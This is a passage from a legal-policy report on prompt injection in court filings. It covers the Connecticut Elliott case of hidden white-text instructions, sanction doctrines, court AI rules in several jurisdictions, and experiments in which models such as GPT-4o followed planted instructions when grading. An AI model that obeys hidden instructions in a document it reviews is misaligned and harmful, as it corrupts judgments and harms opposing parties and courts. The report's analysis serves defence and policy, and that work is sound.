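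A closer American authority was *Tov Realty v. Suarez*, in which the Connecticut Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer on 9 June over citations that an AI tool had made up. Spader distinguished it on intent, because a lawyer who files a fabricated citation has usually failed to check it, whereas Elliott acted deliberately. Bush and Gray also draw attention to a passage about why litigants lose perspective. AI tools tend to agree with their users, so a person who asks only for support gets it in fluent prose and may conclude that the loss was illegitimate when the argument fails. Spader may have had Elliott in mind, since Elliott treated one-word denials as a sign that nobody had read his papers.

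Finally, Spader considered proportionality. He called it "stunning" that Elliott had hidden new messages after receiving notice of the hearing, and he expected the practice to spread if courts left it unpunished. He still chose what he considered the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. He took away Elliott's access to electronic filing, which Elliott had misused, but did not bar him from the courthouse.

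Above the Law calls this response remarkably mild. The fine at Parauapebas was R$84,250, and many American lawyers have had to pay for carelessness. In November 2025, according to Ropes & Gray, a federal judge in Connecticut imposed a $500 sanction on a lawyer who had relied on citations generated by an AI research tool. Elliott acted on purpose and paid nothing, but he had no lawyer, his instruction had influenced no ruling, and there was only one working day between the order and the hearing. That is probably enough notice for a restriction on how someone files, but a judge who wanted to impose a large fine would have to allow more time.

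Elliott told 404 Media that the sanction was unfair and would not necessarily work, because obscured text can enter the record when a clerk scans a paper filing. The law firm Alston & Bird, however, calls prompt injection an inherently digital tactic that paper filing will prevent. Paper filing does block the white text Elliott used, which does not survive printing, and it makes some other methods harder. But the court's scanner and OCR can still turn other marks on a page into machine-readable text.

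### The court does use AI

Spader wrote that Connecticut's Judicial Branch does not use AI to review filings and that he had worked from a printed copy of the motion, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Many accounts of the case, including the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), state more broadly that the court does not use AI.

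He disclosed in the decision that he does use AI for other work. He used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas judgment into English and the AI features of Westlaw, a legal research service, to check his authorities and legal principles. He also runs programs to check the spelling, syntax and structure of his drafts. He added that the judgment and the reasoning remained his own.

The difference matters because a court's exposure depends on which documents reach a model. None of the uses Spader listed involved a litigant's filing, so Elliott's text could not have reached a model through them. But translation does put an outside document into a general-purpose model. A judgment about a planted instruction is likely to quote it, so Spader probably gave Gemini a text containing a command written for a machine, though one that a court had already identified. If the foreign document had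 been a party's exhibit, the same harmless-looking step would have let that party put text into the judge's tool. A judge can truthfully say that the court does not review filings with AI and still be exposed through translation.

### "I was auditing the court"

Elliott defended himself more fully in an email to 404 Media after the decision. He argued that even on the reading least favourable to him, the instruction could have led to only two outcomes. Either the court had no AI review system and nobody would ever discover the text, or it had one that would process the text and so confirm that an AI had processed the document, which was the purpose of the audit. He described the later messages as invisible jokes and cultural references, meant partly as reminders that he was a human being going through a difficult experience.

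The concern behind this is legitimate. A litigant who receives a one-word order cannot tell how much attention the court gave the motion, and American courts don't always disclose their use of AI. If a court let a model decide motions, the public would have good reason to want to know.

But the first of Elliott's two outcomes did not happen. The court had no AI review system, and a person found the text anyway. The second outcome would not have been an audit, because he could not have interpreted the result. If the court had granted the default, he could not have known whether a tool had obeyed the instruction or the judge had simply agreed with him. He would have learned just as little from a refusal, since a model might read such text and ignore it. When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a ruling, ChatGPT ruled against it. Asked afterwards about prompt injection, ChatGPT replied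 that it had noticed the instruction and disregarded it.

The wording is the clearest evidence against Elliott's claim that this was an audit. He asked for agreement and for the ruling that the clerk had refused, but he needed neither to find out whether a machine was reading. He also left out a third possible outcome, in which the defendant's lawyers ran the motion through their own AI tool. That would have revealed nothing about the court and might have damaged the defence. He called it an audit only after the judge had caught him. An auditor who was worried about misleading a court could have lodged a sealed explanation beforehand or asked how the court handled filings.

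Spader did not believe his explanation, and the jokes made it less credible. Someone testing whether anyone reads the filings has the answer once a judge orders a hearing about them. Spader also thought hidden jokes defied logic in a case with such serious allegations.

### "Nothing was affected"

The instruction reached no model and changed no ruling. Spader replied that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the instruction to a concealed falsehood, which is improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it.

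This seems right in principle. If liability depended on effect, the same act would be innocent or culpable depending on the court's software, which the filer usually does not know. The people whose instructions worked best would also be the hardest to catch. Lee and Wood add that a court's lack of AI offers protection only until the court adopts the technology.

Spader wrote that Elliott had aimed at whatever tool any reader of the motion might use, and its readers included the defence lawyers as well as the court. No account of the case mentions whether the lawyers used AI on the motion.

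The argument has merit when a court decides how much to punish, and some American sanctions depend on harm. A lawyer or litigant who caused no extra cost may owe no compensation, and a judgment that the injection did not influence does not need reopening. Elliott was wrong to conclude from the lack of effect that there had been no abuse.

### "I represented myself"

American courts read the filings of people without lawyers generously. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, cites the US Supreme Court's statement of the rule in *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007). The rule is meant to keep people from losing good claims because they cannot draft like lawyers. Spader accepted this but held that the leniency responds to a lack of legal training and "stops at the misuse of the process itself".

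Elliott did not need legal training to know that the judge could not see white text. A warning would probably be the right first response to a litigant who copied the trick from the internet without understanding that it was wrong, but Elliott received a warning and continued. His lack of a lawyer mattered more to the remedy, because Spader wanted to keep the court accessible to someone who has to file his own papers. Separately, Spader welcomed AI as a way to help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

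### What other courts could use

*Elliott* is an unpublished trial-court decision, so it binds no other court. No other American decision on a planted instruction had come to public notice by early December 2026. The next judge who finds such an instruction will have to choose among grounds that courts developed for other misconduct. Most of the grounds below are federal. State courts such as Connecticut's have their own versions, which often differ in detail.

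| Ground | Whom it reaches | Is bad faith necessary? | Is an effect necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Lawyers and self-represented parties | Usually not, but some courts require it when the judge acts unprompted | No |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers; courts disagree about self-represented parties | In some circuits; recklessness is enough in others | Extra proceedings and costs, but not a changed judgment |
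| Inherent power | Anyone who abuses the court's process | Yes, for an award of legal fees | No, but fees cannot exceed the cost the misconduct caused |
| Fraud on the court, to reopen a judgment | Often only lawyers and other officers of the court | Yes, though some courts accept recklessness | Usually the court must have been deceived |
| Contempt | Anyone who disobeys an order or obstructs the court | For criminal contempt, a wilful act | No changed judgment, but sometimes actual obstruction |
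| Professional-conduct rules | Lawyers | Usually knowledge or dishonesty | No |

### Rule 11 and section 1927

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the nearest federal equivalent of Connecticut's certification. Anyone who presents a signed paper to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal and factual claims have a proper basis and that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or needless delay. Courts apply a mainly objective test based on what a reasonable person would have done, so an honest but careless lawyer can break the rule. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several patent lawyers for signing briefs that contained fabricated authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026).

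The rule's ban on improper purposes would cover a planted instruction. The examples in the rule are not exhaustive, and an attempt to corrupt the reader's tools is plainly improper. A lawyer might answer that the motion itself had merit, a defense that has some support for complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Townsend v. Holman Consulting* (1990) that a complaint with a sound legal and factual basis does not break the rule merely because the person filing it had a bad motive. The reason, that people with good claims should be able to bring them, has little force for hidden text, because a court can punish the hidden part without penalizing anyone for bringing the claim.

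An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the motion cannot go ahead. This safe harbour makes sense for weak arguments, which courts want withdrawn, but it would also let a lawyer who planted an instruction delete it after the other side found it and avoid the sanctions motion.

A judge who finds the text can avoid the safe harbour by issuing an order to show cause, as Spader did under Connecticut law. Under Rule 11, the judge can then impose a penalty payable to the court or a non-monetary sanction, but cannot order the filer to pay the opponent's fees. Some appeals courts also require more proof when the judge starts the process this way. The Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts in Connecticut, held in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003) that a judge must find actual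 bad faith if the lawyer had no opportunity to withdraw the paper. The First Circuit, in neighbouring New England states, rejected that requirement in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005). The difference would seldom matter with text as explicit as Elliott's, but it could for a lawyer who signed a file that a colleague had prepared.

A sanction under the rule may go no further than necessary to deter repetition. A federal judge could not simply copy Spader's sanction. Under Federal Rule 5, people without lawyers may file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it, so in some districts a litigant like Elliott would already be filing on paper.

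A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets courts make lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" personally pay the extra costs and legal fees they caused. The Second Circuit requires bad faith, while other circuits accept reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties. Most courts that have considered the question do not apply the statute to people who represent themselves, but the Ninth Circuit has.

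The statute is poorly suited to punishing a planted instruction. A hidden paragraph in a motion does not multiply proceedings until somebody finds it, and several courts have held that the document that opens a case cannot multiply proceedings because none exist yet. The statute would be more useful against a lawyer who denied planting the text and forced the other side through months of argument over who did.

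### Inherent power after *Chambers*

Inherent power has fewer gaps. The leading case is *Chambers v. NASCO*, which the US Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1991. G. Russell Chambers had agreed to sell a television station to NASCO, then changed his mind. He tried to defeat the sale by transferring property out of the court's reach, then fought the lawsuit with false filings and delay. The trial judge ordered him to pay all of NASCO's litigation costs, almost $1 million.

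A federal court has inherent power to order a party to pay the other side's fees if the party has acted in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly or for oppressive reasons. The Supreme Court rejected Chambers's argument that Rule 11 and § 1927 had replaced this power. Much of his misconduct lay outside the court papers that Rule 11 covers, and § 1927 did not apply to him because he was not a lawyer. A court should normally use the written rules where they are adequate, but it may use its inherent power where they are not.

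Planted instructions are a good example of why this fallback power exists. It reaches both lawyers and litigants, has no 21-day safe harbour and applies whether or not any software obeyed the instruction. The court must find bad faith, at least before it can shift fees. Judges can infer bad faith from the text itself, because an instruction that is invisible to people and addressed to a machine is hard to explain as an accident. Spader's finding that Elliott deliberately concealed the instruction would probably satisfy the *Chambers* standard. Bad faith is harder to prove against a particular person. If a firm's template contains the text, a court would need evidence about who knew of it.

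An award under inherent power is also limited to the fees that the injured party would not have paid without the misconduct. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber v. Haeger* (2017), the Supreme Court set aside an award of $2.7 million because the trial judge had not applied that limit. In a case like *Elliott*, the award might cover the time spent examining the filings and attending the hearing. It would be larger if the opponent's lawyers had relied on a corrupted summary and had to redo their work. The no-effect defence therefore reduces what a filer owes under inherent power, though it does not excuse the filing. To punish beyond compensation, a court must provide the protections of a criminal case, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

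Courts can also use this power to strike a document or, in an extreme case, dismiss a claim. They have treated concealment harshly in other AI cases. Ropes & Gray describes one in which a petitioner had other people use generative AI and then hid this from the court. The court struck the motion with prejudice, so the petitioner could not file it again.

### Fraud on the court

*Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944) concerned a document with a false author. Hartford wanted a patent on a glassmaking machine, so its representatives wrote an article praising the machine and arranged for a trade journal to publish it under the name of a union president. A federal appeals court relied on the article when it upheld the patent in 1932. Hazel-Atlas later obtained proof of the deception, and the Supreme Court ordered the judgment set aside.

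Hartford's conduct closely resembles prompt injection, since in both a party presents its own advocacy to the court disguised as something else. Hartford also raised a version of the no-effect defence, arguing that the article had not been essential to the ruling. The Supreme Court refused to weigh how much the article had contributed, reasoning that Hartford had thought it important enough to fabricate and so could not dispute that it worked.

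Lower courts have since narrowed the doctrine, mainly because it allows a party to attack a judgment long after the normal deadlines. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit required an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that in fact deceived the court. Elliott's conduct would not meet that test, because he was an ordinary litigant rather than a lawyer, and so not an officer of the court, and because Spader was not deceived.

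Courts apply a looser version of fraud on the court while a case is still pending. In *Aoude v. Mobil Oil* (1989), the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit because the claimant had attached a bogus agreement to the complaint. It described fraud on the court as a deliberate scheme to interfere with impartial judgment by improperly influencing the decision-maker or unfairly hampering the other side. The scheme itself is enough, so the claimant could not avoid dismissal by pointing out that the fraud had failed. An instruction that tells a court's tool to favour one party fits that description well. To dismiss a case on this ground, a judge would need clear and convincing evidence and would have to explain why a milder sanction was not enough.

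### Contempt

Contempt is the most severe courtroom sanction because it can lead to prison, but it is a poor fit for a first offence. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 401, covers disobedience of a court's order and misbehaviour in or near its presence that obstructs justice. Someone who uploads a motion from home has not misbehaved in the courtroom, and in *Nye v. United States* (1941) the Supreme Court read "near" to mean physically near. In *In re McConnell* (1962) it also required an actual obstruction, which is difficult to show if no AI tool processed the injected text.

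Disobedience is a stronger ground for contempt once a judge has intervened. Elliott hid his first instruction before any order prohibited it, but he hid the later messages after a judge had specifically warned him about concealed text in an order. Whether that would support contempt depends on the order's wording, since a warning that concealment may bring punishment is not quite a command to stop. A judge who wants to keep contempt available should phrase the prohibition as a command.

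The proof required depends on the purpose of the contempt sanction. Civil contempt is used to secure compliance or compensate the other side, and a person can commit it without intending to. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation, so the court must find beyond reasonable doubt that the person wilfully violated the order. A court can find either kind of contempt for disobeying an order even if the disobedience did not change the judgment.

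### Professional-conduct rules

A lawyer who plants an instruction risks professional discipline as well as a sanction in the case. Each state regulates its own lawyers, mostly through rules based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Courts can refer lawyers to the disciplinary authorities, which can reprimand, suspend or disbar them. Bush and Gray point to Rule 3.3 on candour, Rule 3.4 on fairness to the opponent and Rule 8.4(d), which forbids conduct that prejudices the administration of justice.

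The candour rule may not cover prompt injection. It mainly prohibits knowingly false statements of fact or law and false evidence, and a command to a machine may not be a statement at all. Rule 3.5, on ex parte contact, has a similar gap. It forbids improper communication with a judge, juror or other official, and a lawyer could object that software is none of these. A disciplinary tribunal could reply that the lawyer was trying to reach the judge through the tool, but it would have to stretch the rule's wording to apply it directly. Spader's comparison is still persuasive as a reason to punish under inherent power.

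Rule 8.4(c) avoids the difficulty because it covers dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation in general. Hiding text from the judge and the opponent while sending it to their software is deceitful in the ordinary sense of the word. Rule 8.4(a) also prohibits attempts to break the other rules, so a lawyer could not escape discipline by showing that the court had no AI. The tribunal would still need to establish what the lawyer knew, because a signature alone does not prove deceit.

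None of these rules applied to Elliott, who was not a lawyer.

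## Do existing court rules on AI cover manipulated filings?

Most court rules on AI respond to lawyers who filed citations that a chatbot had made up. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited six nonexistent precedents from ChatGPT, as Dias Filho recounts in *Inteligência Artificial (IA) na Advocacia Brasileira* (2026). The obvious remedy is to require someone to check what the AI wrote. Instructions planted in a filing are a different problem because they corrupt the input to another person's AI tool, and a lawyer can write them without using AI.

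A rule about false output may still cover manipulated input if it imposes a general duty of honesty alongside the duty to check, or if it requires judges to check a tool's output whatever caused the error. Its usefulness depends on whom it binds. A duty on judges gives a court no ground to punish a filer, and binding filers does not make the court's software any safer.

### Rules for people who file documents

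Connecticut's Practice Book § 4-9 requires anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI to independently verify the tool's output. Judge Spader, who took away Matthew Elliott's access to electronic filing, wrote that hidden instructions were "not among the dangers we contemplated" in that rule, as Berman quotes him. His remark is some evidence of what the rule was meant to cover, since the judges of Connecticut's Superior Court adopt the Practice Book's rules themselves.

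Even so, § 4-9 played some part in his decision. According to Bush and Gray, he found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification that §§ 4-2(b) and 4-9 require. The two statements are consistent if planted text is covered by the certification that goes with a signed filing but not by the duty to check AI output.

Rules that make filers disclose their use of AI have a wider gap. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, collects several examples:

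- The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page.
- A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also wants to know which tool the filer used and for which passages, and requires a certificate that every citation is accurate. He can refer a lawyer who ignores the order to the state bar or impose a fine.
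- In New South Wales, witness statements must declare that AI did not generate their content, and anyone who uses AI for written submissions must verify the citations.

These rules cover how a filer makes a document, which has little to do with how the document might affect its reader's software. Suppose a lawyer writes a brief without AI and adds a line of white text instructing any AI tool to favour her client. She would have nothing to disclose under the Texas rule, and she could truthfully declare that she used no AI. She would also comply if she drafted the visible brief with AI, disclosed that and verified every citation. She would break the Pennsylvania order only if AI had generated the hidden line and she failed to list it.

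The Civil Justice Council warned in its paper that white text can manipulate search engines and language models, and can cause confusion over whether and when somebody altered a document. The warning appears in a passage on forged evidence and deepfakes, but the Council proposed no rule on white text. Its inquiry covered lawyers and expert witnesses, but not judges, people without lawyers, or anyone who uses AI to deliberately put false evidence before a court.

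The Council's final report of October 2026 makes 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction (a set of procedural rules that supplements the main ones), according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Factual witnesses would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to declare AI-generated content in their reports. Lawyers would not have to make a general declaration about AI in their pleadings and written arguments, because the Council considers their existing professional duties sufficient. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would still have to adopt these changes.

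The proposed declarations would also fail to cover white text that a person had typed. An English judge who found some in a lawyer's filing would rely on the older duty not to mislead the court. The Civil Justice Council lists the court's powers when a lawyer presents false information: public criticism, costs orders, striking out the case, referral to the regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. A hidden command may not count as false information, because a command is not a statement of fact. The same doubt arises under the American candour rule.

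People without lawyers have no professional regulator, and the Council acknowledges that they might ignore a duty to declare AI use. It has asked for urgent work on guidance for them. For now, English rules on AI cover these litigants least, and the American case involved a litigant without a lawyer.

Professional guidance for lawyers also deals mainly with their own use of AI. Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) published in July 2024, applies existing duties to generative AI: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour, supervision and reasonable fees. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers face discipline only under their own state's rules. Dias Filho points out that in Brazil, the OAB's Recommendation 001/2024 has a similar structure. It calls for rigorous checking of AI-generated material in court papers, based on article 77 of the Code of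 Civil Procedure, which the Parauapebas judge used to fine two lawyers for hidden text.

The duty of competence may be more useful to the party targeted by a planted instruction. If lawyers must understand the limits of their tools, a lawyer who puts an opponent's brief into a summarising tool arguably ought to know that the brief can contain instructions to the tool. A client who lost a good argument because the tool followed such an instruction might have a complaint against their own lawyer as well as the opponent's. It would be strange to hold only the client's lawyer responsible, but the risk of a complaint gives firms a reason to inspect incoming files.

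### Rules for judges and court staff

The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance on AI in July 2025. It allows judges and staff to use AI, cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it, and recommends that they verify its output independently. It leaves individual courts to write their own policies.

California's Rule of Court 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must protect confidential information and require users to take reasonable steps to check accuracy and correct invented content. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate, similar standard for judges' work on cases is advisory.

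A duty to check AI output applies regardless of what caused the error. If a planted instruction causes a tool to misstate a filing date, a clerk in California who compares the summary with the file will find the error, just as if the model had invented the date. The duty works less well against omissions, because a summary that leaves out an argument has no sentence about it to check. A policy designed for planted instructions would also require staff to check for completeness, at least by comparing the summary with the headings of each party's filing.

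New York's interim policy of October 2025 may do more, although its aim is confidentiality. It limits judges and staff to approved AI products and bars them from uploading filed documents, even public ones, to AI programs that do not run on a private model. This also keeps litigants' text out of commercial chatbots that the court does not control. The policy offers no protection inside the approved tools, however, since a private model can follow a planted instruction as readily as a public one.

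The Judiciary of England and Wales warns judges in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), still current in August 2026, that white text can carry hidden instructions to language models. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the warning was new in the October 2025 version, months before the first fine in Brazil.

The guidance concludes from the warning only that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It also tells them to read the underlying documents themselves and to make sure an AI tool is secure before using it. Reading the documents is the best protection against a summary that leaves something out, but it does not let a judge see white text on the page. The guidance does not explain how to look for such text or what to do after finding some. It applies to judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support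 staff, so it creates no new duty for the person who hid the text.

The Judiciary of England and Wales also describes white text as a form of "fake material", alongside forgeries and deepfakes. The label fits poorly because a petition that contains a planted instruction is still the genuine petition that the party filed. A judge who thinks of the problem as forgery may confirm that the document is genuine without checking it for hidden instructions.

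The guidance's list of signs that someone drafted a document with AI could also mislead a judge, because one sign is an AI prompt left in by accident. A visible line addressed to a chatbot could be such a leftover or an attempt to influence the reader's AI tool, and the judge has to work out which. A leftover prompt usually concerns the writing of the document, such as a request for a more formal tone, so an instruction about how to assess the document is harder to explain that way.

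Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that in October 2026 the same judiciary issued a position statement allowing AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals are broader still and are not binding. They include information security among their principles, and a court could cite that principle when asking for money to test its tools.

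### A duty on suppliers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the vulnerability itself. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but the description fits, even though litigants are authorised to file documents, because they are not authorised to change the tool's output.

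Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The provider can be a company or a court that builds its own tool. Providers who breach these duties can be fined, so the Act is the only one of these instruments that could penalise a supplier for selling a court a tool that follows instructions inserted in petitions.

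The Act does not treat purely administrative tools as high-risk, and it exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that summarises the evidence for a judge probably counts as high-risk, while one that only sorts incoming appeals by subject might not, although a planted instruction could affect both. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A European court that wants this protection earlier has to require it in its contract with the supplier.

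### Resolution 615 and the CNJ's technical note

Brazil has dealt with planted instructions in more detail than these other jurisdictions, mostly through advice. Its binding rules on AI in courts are in CNJ Resolution 615 of 11 March 2025, which created a national committee on AI in the judiciary, set up risk categories with yearly review, and banned the use of sealed data in commercial language models. Under article 19, AI may only assist a judge, who must interpret, verify and critically review its output and remains fully responsible for the decision. Article 32 requires systems to let users examine the generated content and the data behind it.

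These duties fall on courts. The resolution does not directly bind lawyers, as Dias Filho notes, though it affects how courts process their filings. It predates the first fines by more than a year. In CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), the proceedings of a Brazilian law conference, Ramos Neto and colleagues criticize the resolution for requiring security, audits and monitoring in general terms without explaining how to detect or prevent prompt injection. They also object that judges need not register their use of outside AI tools, so some of the most exposed uses may leave no official record.

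Ramos Neto and colleagues then argue that the resolution already covers successful attacks, because the court itself is in breach when one succeeds. If a planted instruction produces the result its author wanted and nobody notices, they reason, nobody carried out the critical review that article 19 requires. They consider an undetected attack worse than a detected one, because the court then shows the lack of openness that regulation was meant to limit among lawyers, and because nobody can respond to an attack they do not know about.

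The argument rightly focuses on the court, but the inference is too strong, because even a careful reviewer can miss a fault. A judge might compare a summary with the petition, find every sentence accurate, and miss a shift in emphasis that an injected instruction caused. The CNJ itself accepts that human supervision can become a formality when judges lack logs, source references and warnings about suspicious passages. An undetected attack is therefore a good reason to investigate how the court reviewed the output, and investigators might find negligence, poor equipment or bad luck.

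The CNJ's technical note on prompt injection developed from a preliminary study for a security programme called Proseg-IA. The national AI committee issued its opinion of the study on 27 May 2026, fifteen days after the Parauapebas judgment. The committee thought some measures were ready to recommend without waiting for the whole programme. The CNJ's plenary approved them unanimously on 9 June.

Rodrigo Badaró, the councillor who presented the proposal, had co-written an article on the threat of prompt injection to judicial impartiality in September 2025, before the Brazilian cases became public. His reasons for the proposal appear in the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica* (2026). He cited the Pará labour court's report that Galileu had detected and blocked the hidden text at Parauapebas, and the STJ's announcement a few days later that it had found petitions with planted instructions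 and was mapping them with a view to sanctions. He concluded that pointing out that a human makes the decision was no longer enough, because judges and staff need technical means to identify, isolate and document injection attempts.

The plenary adopted a thesis in three parts. The first is that protecting AI systems against deliberate manipulation is part of governing judicial AI and is necessary for information security and public trust. The second is that prompt injection requires coordinated national guidance, especially where systems process outside documents or answer in natural language. The third lists the necessary protections, including safe document intake, treating case files as untrusted data, output filters, audit logs, training and meaningful human supervision.

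The note is a set of recommendations rather than binding law, even though the plenary adopted the thesis unanimously. Its stated purpose is "to propose measures" to courts, and most of its provisions are worded as recommendations or suggestions. It sorts technical safeguards into initial, recommended and advanced levels, and advises courts to begin with the most exposed systems. The CNJ attributes this caution to the cost and difficulty of doing everything at once, which could lead courts to comply only on paper. That concern is reasonable given how many AI tools the court system has.

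The note still has some legal weight. Resolution 615 requires courts to keep their AI systems secure, and the note sets out what the CNJ thinks security against planted instructions involves. A court that ignored the note and then suffered an attack would find it hard to argue that it had met that duty. The note also recommends including security requirements in future AI contracts and gradually changing existing ones. Those requirements would bind any supplier that signed a contract containing them.

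The note creates no new rule for lawyers. Badaró's vote called for the response to include liability criteria, but the CNJ expressly leaves sanctions to individual judges and asks only that courts record a detected instruction in the case file. The note covers only courts under the CNJ's administrative control, so it excludes the STF, where lawyers hid text in at least two cases that year.

The CNJ left room for binding rules later. The best-known state-level follow-up is another technical note, which Acre's courts adopted in July.

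The table compares the main instruments on the points that matter for a planted instruction.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach planted instructions? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut § 4-9 | People who file | Through good-faith certification, not the duty to check AI output | Court sanctions |
| AI disclosure rules (Texas, Pennsylvania) | People who file | Only by chance | Court sanctions |
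| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Nobody directly; it advises lawyers | Through general duties | State discipline, under state rules |
| US federal interim guidance | Nobody strictly; it advises judges and staff | Only by checking output | None of its own |
| California Rule 10.430 | Courts, and through their policies staff and judges outside casework | Only by checking output | Court administration |
| New York interim policy | Judges and staff | Partly, by limiting which tools receive filings | Court administration |
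| England and Wales judicial guidance | Nobody strictly; it advises judges and staff | Yes, as a warning | None of its own |
| UNESCO guidelines | Nobody | Through a general security principle | None |
| EU AI Act, article 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Yes, in substance | Fines, after the postponed start date |
| CNJ Resolution 615/2025 | Brazilian courts under the CNJ | Through general security and review duties | CNJ oversight |
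| CNJ technical note | The same courts, as recommendations | Yes, by name | None of its own |

### Would an express ban help?

Spader thought the duties of good faith and candour applied in full even without a specific rule. There is a good argument for relying on those duties and not adding one. Ramos Neto and colleagues, who want new rules, cite the Brazilian proceduralist Fredie Didier Jr. for the view that a general duty of good faith is better than a list, because no legislature can foresee every form of disloyal conduct. For example, a 2025 ban on white text might have missed an instruction in a file's metadata. Every judge known to have ruled on planted instructions has found some existing ground to act, and nobody has seriously argued that hiding them is allowed.

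An express ban is easier to justify as a way to clarify the consequences of the conduct than as a way to establish that it is wrong. Ramos Neto and colleagues complain that Brazilian judges have to fit new conduct into old categories and that each judge improvises the procedure. They accept that the Parauapebas fine was justified on its facts, but worry that judges could apply its reasoning selectively by treating whatever they dislike as outside a lawyer's proper work. They also report an objection from Nunes, Pereira and Chalfun, who think that imposing fines directly on lawyers endangers the profession's safeguards and that both the Code and the CNJ's rules may need changes.

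They propose a national protocol under which lawyers would declare their use of AI and be expressly forbidden to insert hidden commands. Courts would disclose which AI tools they use, clean incoming text and follow a set procedure for expert examination. The OAB would define a specific disciplinary offence and decide cases within a reasonable time.

The declaration of AI use is the weakest item because, like the Texas rule, it would miss an instruction typed by hand. The ban would be more useful, but it would not solve the main difficulty in Brazil, which is that Article 77 of the Code exempts lawyers from the fine that the Parauapebas judge imposed. The CNJ can issue a resolution on how courts run their systems, but the Code is a federal statute, so only Congress can change the exemption.

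In the United States, a short certification might achieve more than a ban. A filer could certify that the file contains no hidden text intended to influence software that reads it. A lawyer who signed this knowing of a planted instruction would be making a false statement to the court, so the candour rule would clearly apply. The certification would also give fair notice to filers without a lawyer. It would not show who in a large firm planted the text, but it would give the signer a reason to check the file.

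A rule against manipulated filings should require both concealment and an intention to influence the reader's software. A ban on all hidden text would also cover the OCR layer in scanned exhibits and the image descriptions that blind readers rely on. A ban on all instructions to AI would also cover a litigant's open request that no AI tool summarise the filing. Intention is harder to prove than the presence of white text, but without that requirement the rule would penalise people for filing ordinary scans.

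A ban on manipulated filings binds only the filer, however well it is drafted. The duties of candour and good faith, as these cases apply them, require litigants to be honest with the court, but they do not require the court to test its summarising tool or tell the parties that it has one. The absence of such requirements did not matter in Connecticut's *Elliott* case because no AI tool read the motion. Where a tool does read filings, rules that bind courts and suppliers are more urgent. Of the instruments that address manipulation directly, the EU's is postponed and Brazil's is a recommendation.

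## How often do planted instructions change a model's output?

No public test has measured how often planted instructions change the output of a court's own AI tool. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a language model grades an essay, reviews a scientific paper or picks the better of two answers. In those tasks, as in court, the model assesses a text whose author wants a particular result. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which a planted instruction changes the output as the attacker intended.

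The rate varies so much between models that an overall average would not be informative. Simple planted instructions almost completely controlled the output of some models from 2024 and 2025. In 2026 tests, similar instructions barely changed the scores that the strongest models gave, although some smaller models still followed them most of the time. These tests mostly measure scores, but a court is more likely to use a model for a summary or a draft.

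### Exam files, graders and comparisons in 2025

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 PDF files containing sums such as 1 + 2. They compared the models' answers when the file had no planted instruction, a visible instruction to give a particular answer, or a hidden one. The sums were so easy that a wrong answer probably came from the instruction.

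GPT-4o followed the planted instructions most often. On one multiple-choice question, it gave all five wrong answers specified in the hidden text, two of which were not among the options. On the same question, DeepSeek-V3 gave none of those answers when the text was hidden, but all five when it was visible. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) never gave a wrong answer specified in hidden text, although two of them each failed once to pick an option. Visible instructions worked on more models than hidden ones, perhaps because some services never passed the hidden white text to the model.

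The study is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. It gives no overall success rate, and each result seems to be a single answer to a single file. Gemini 2.5 Flash got some sums wrong even with no planted instruction present. In one set of results, DeepSeek-V3 picked an option that did not exist when given a file that supposedly contained no planted text. The planted text would have named that same option, which suggests that the researchers mixed up some runs or entries.

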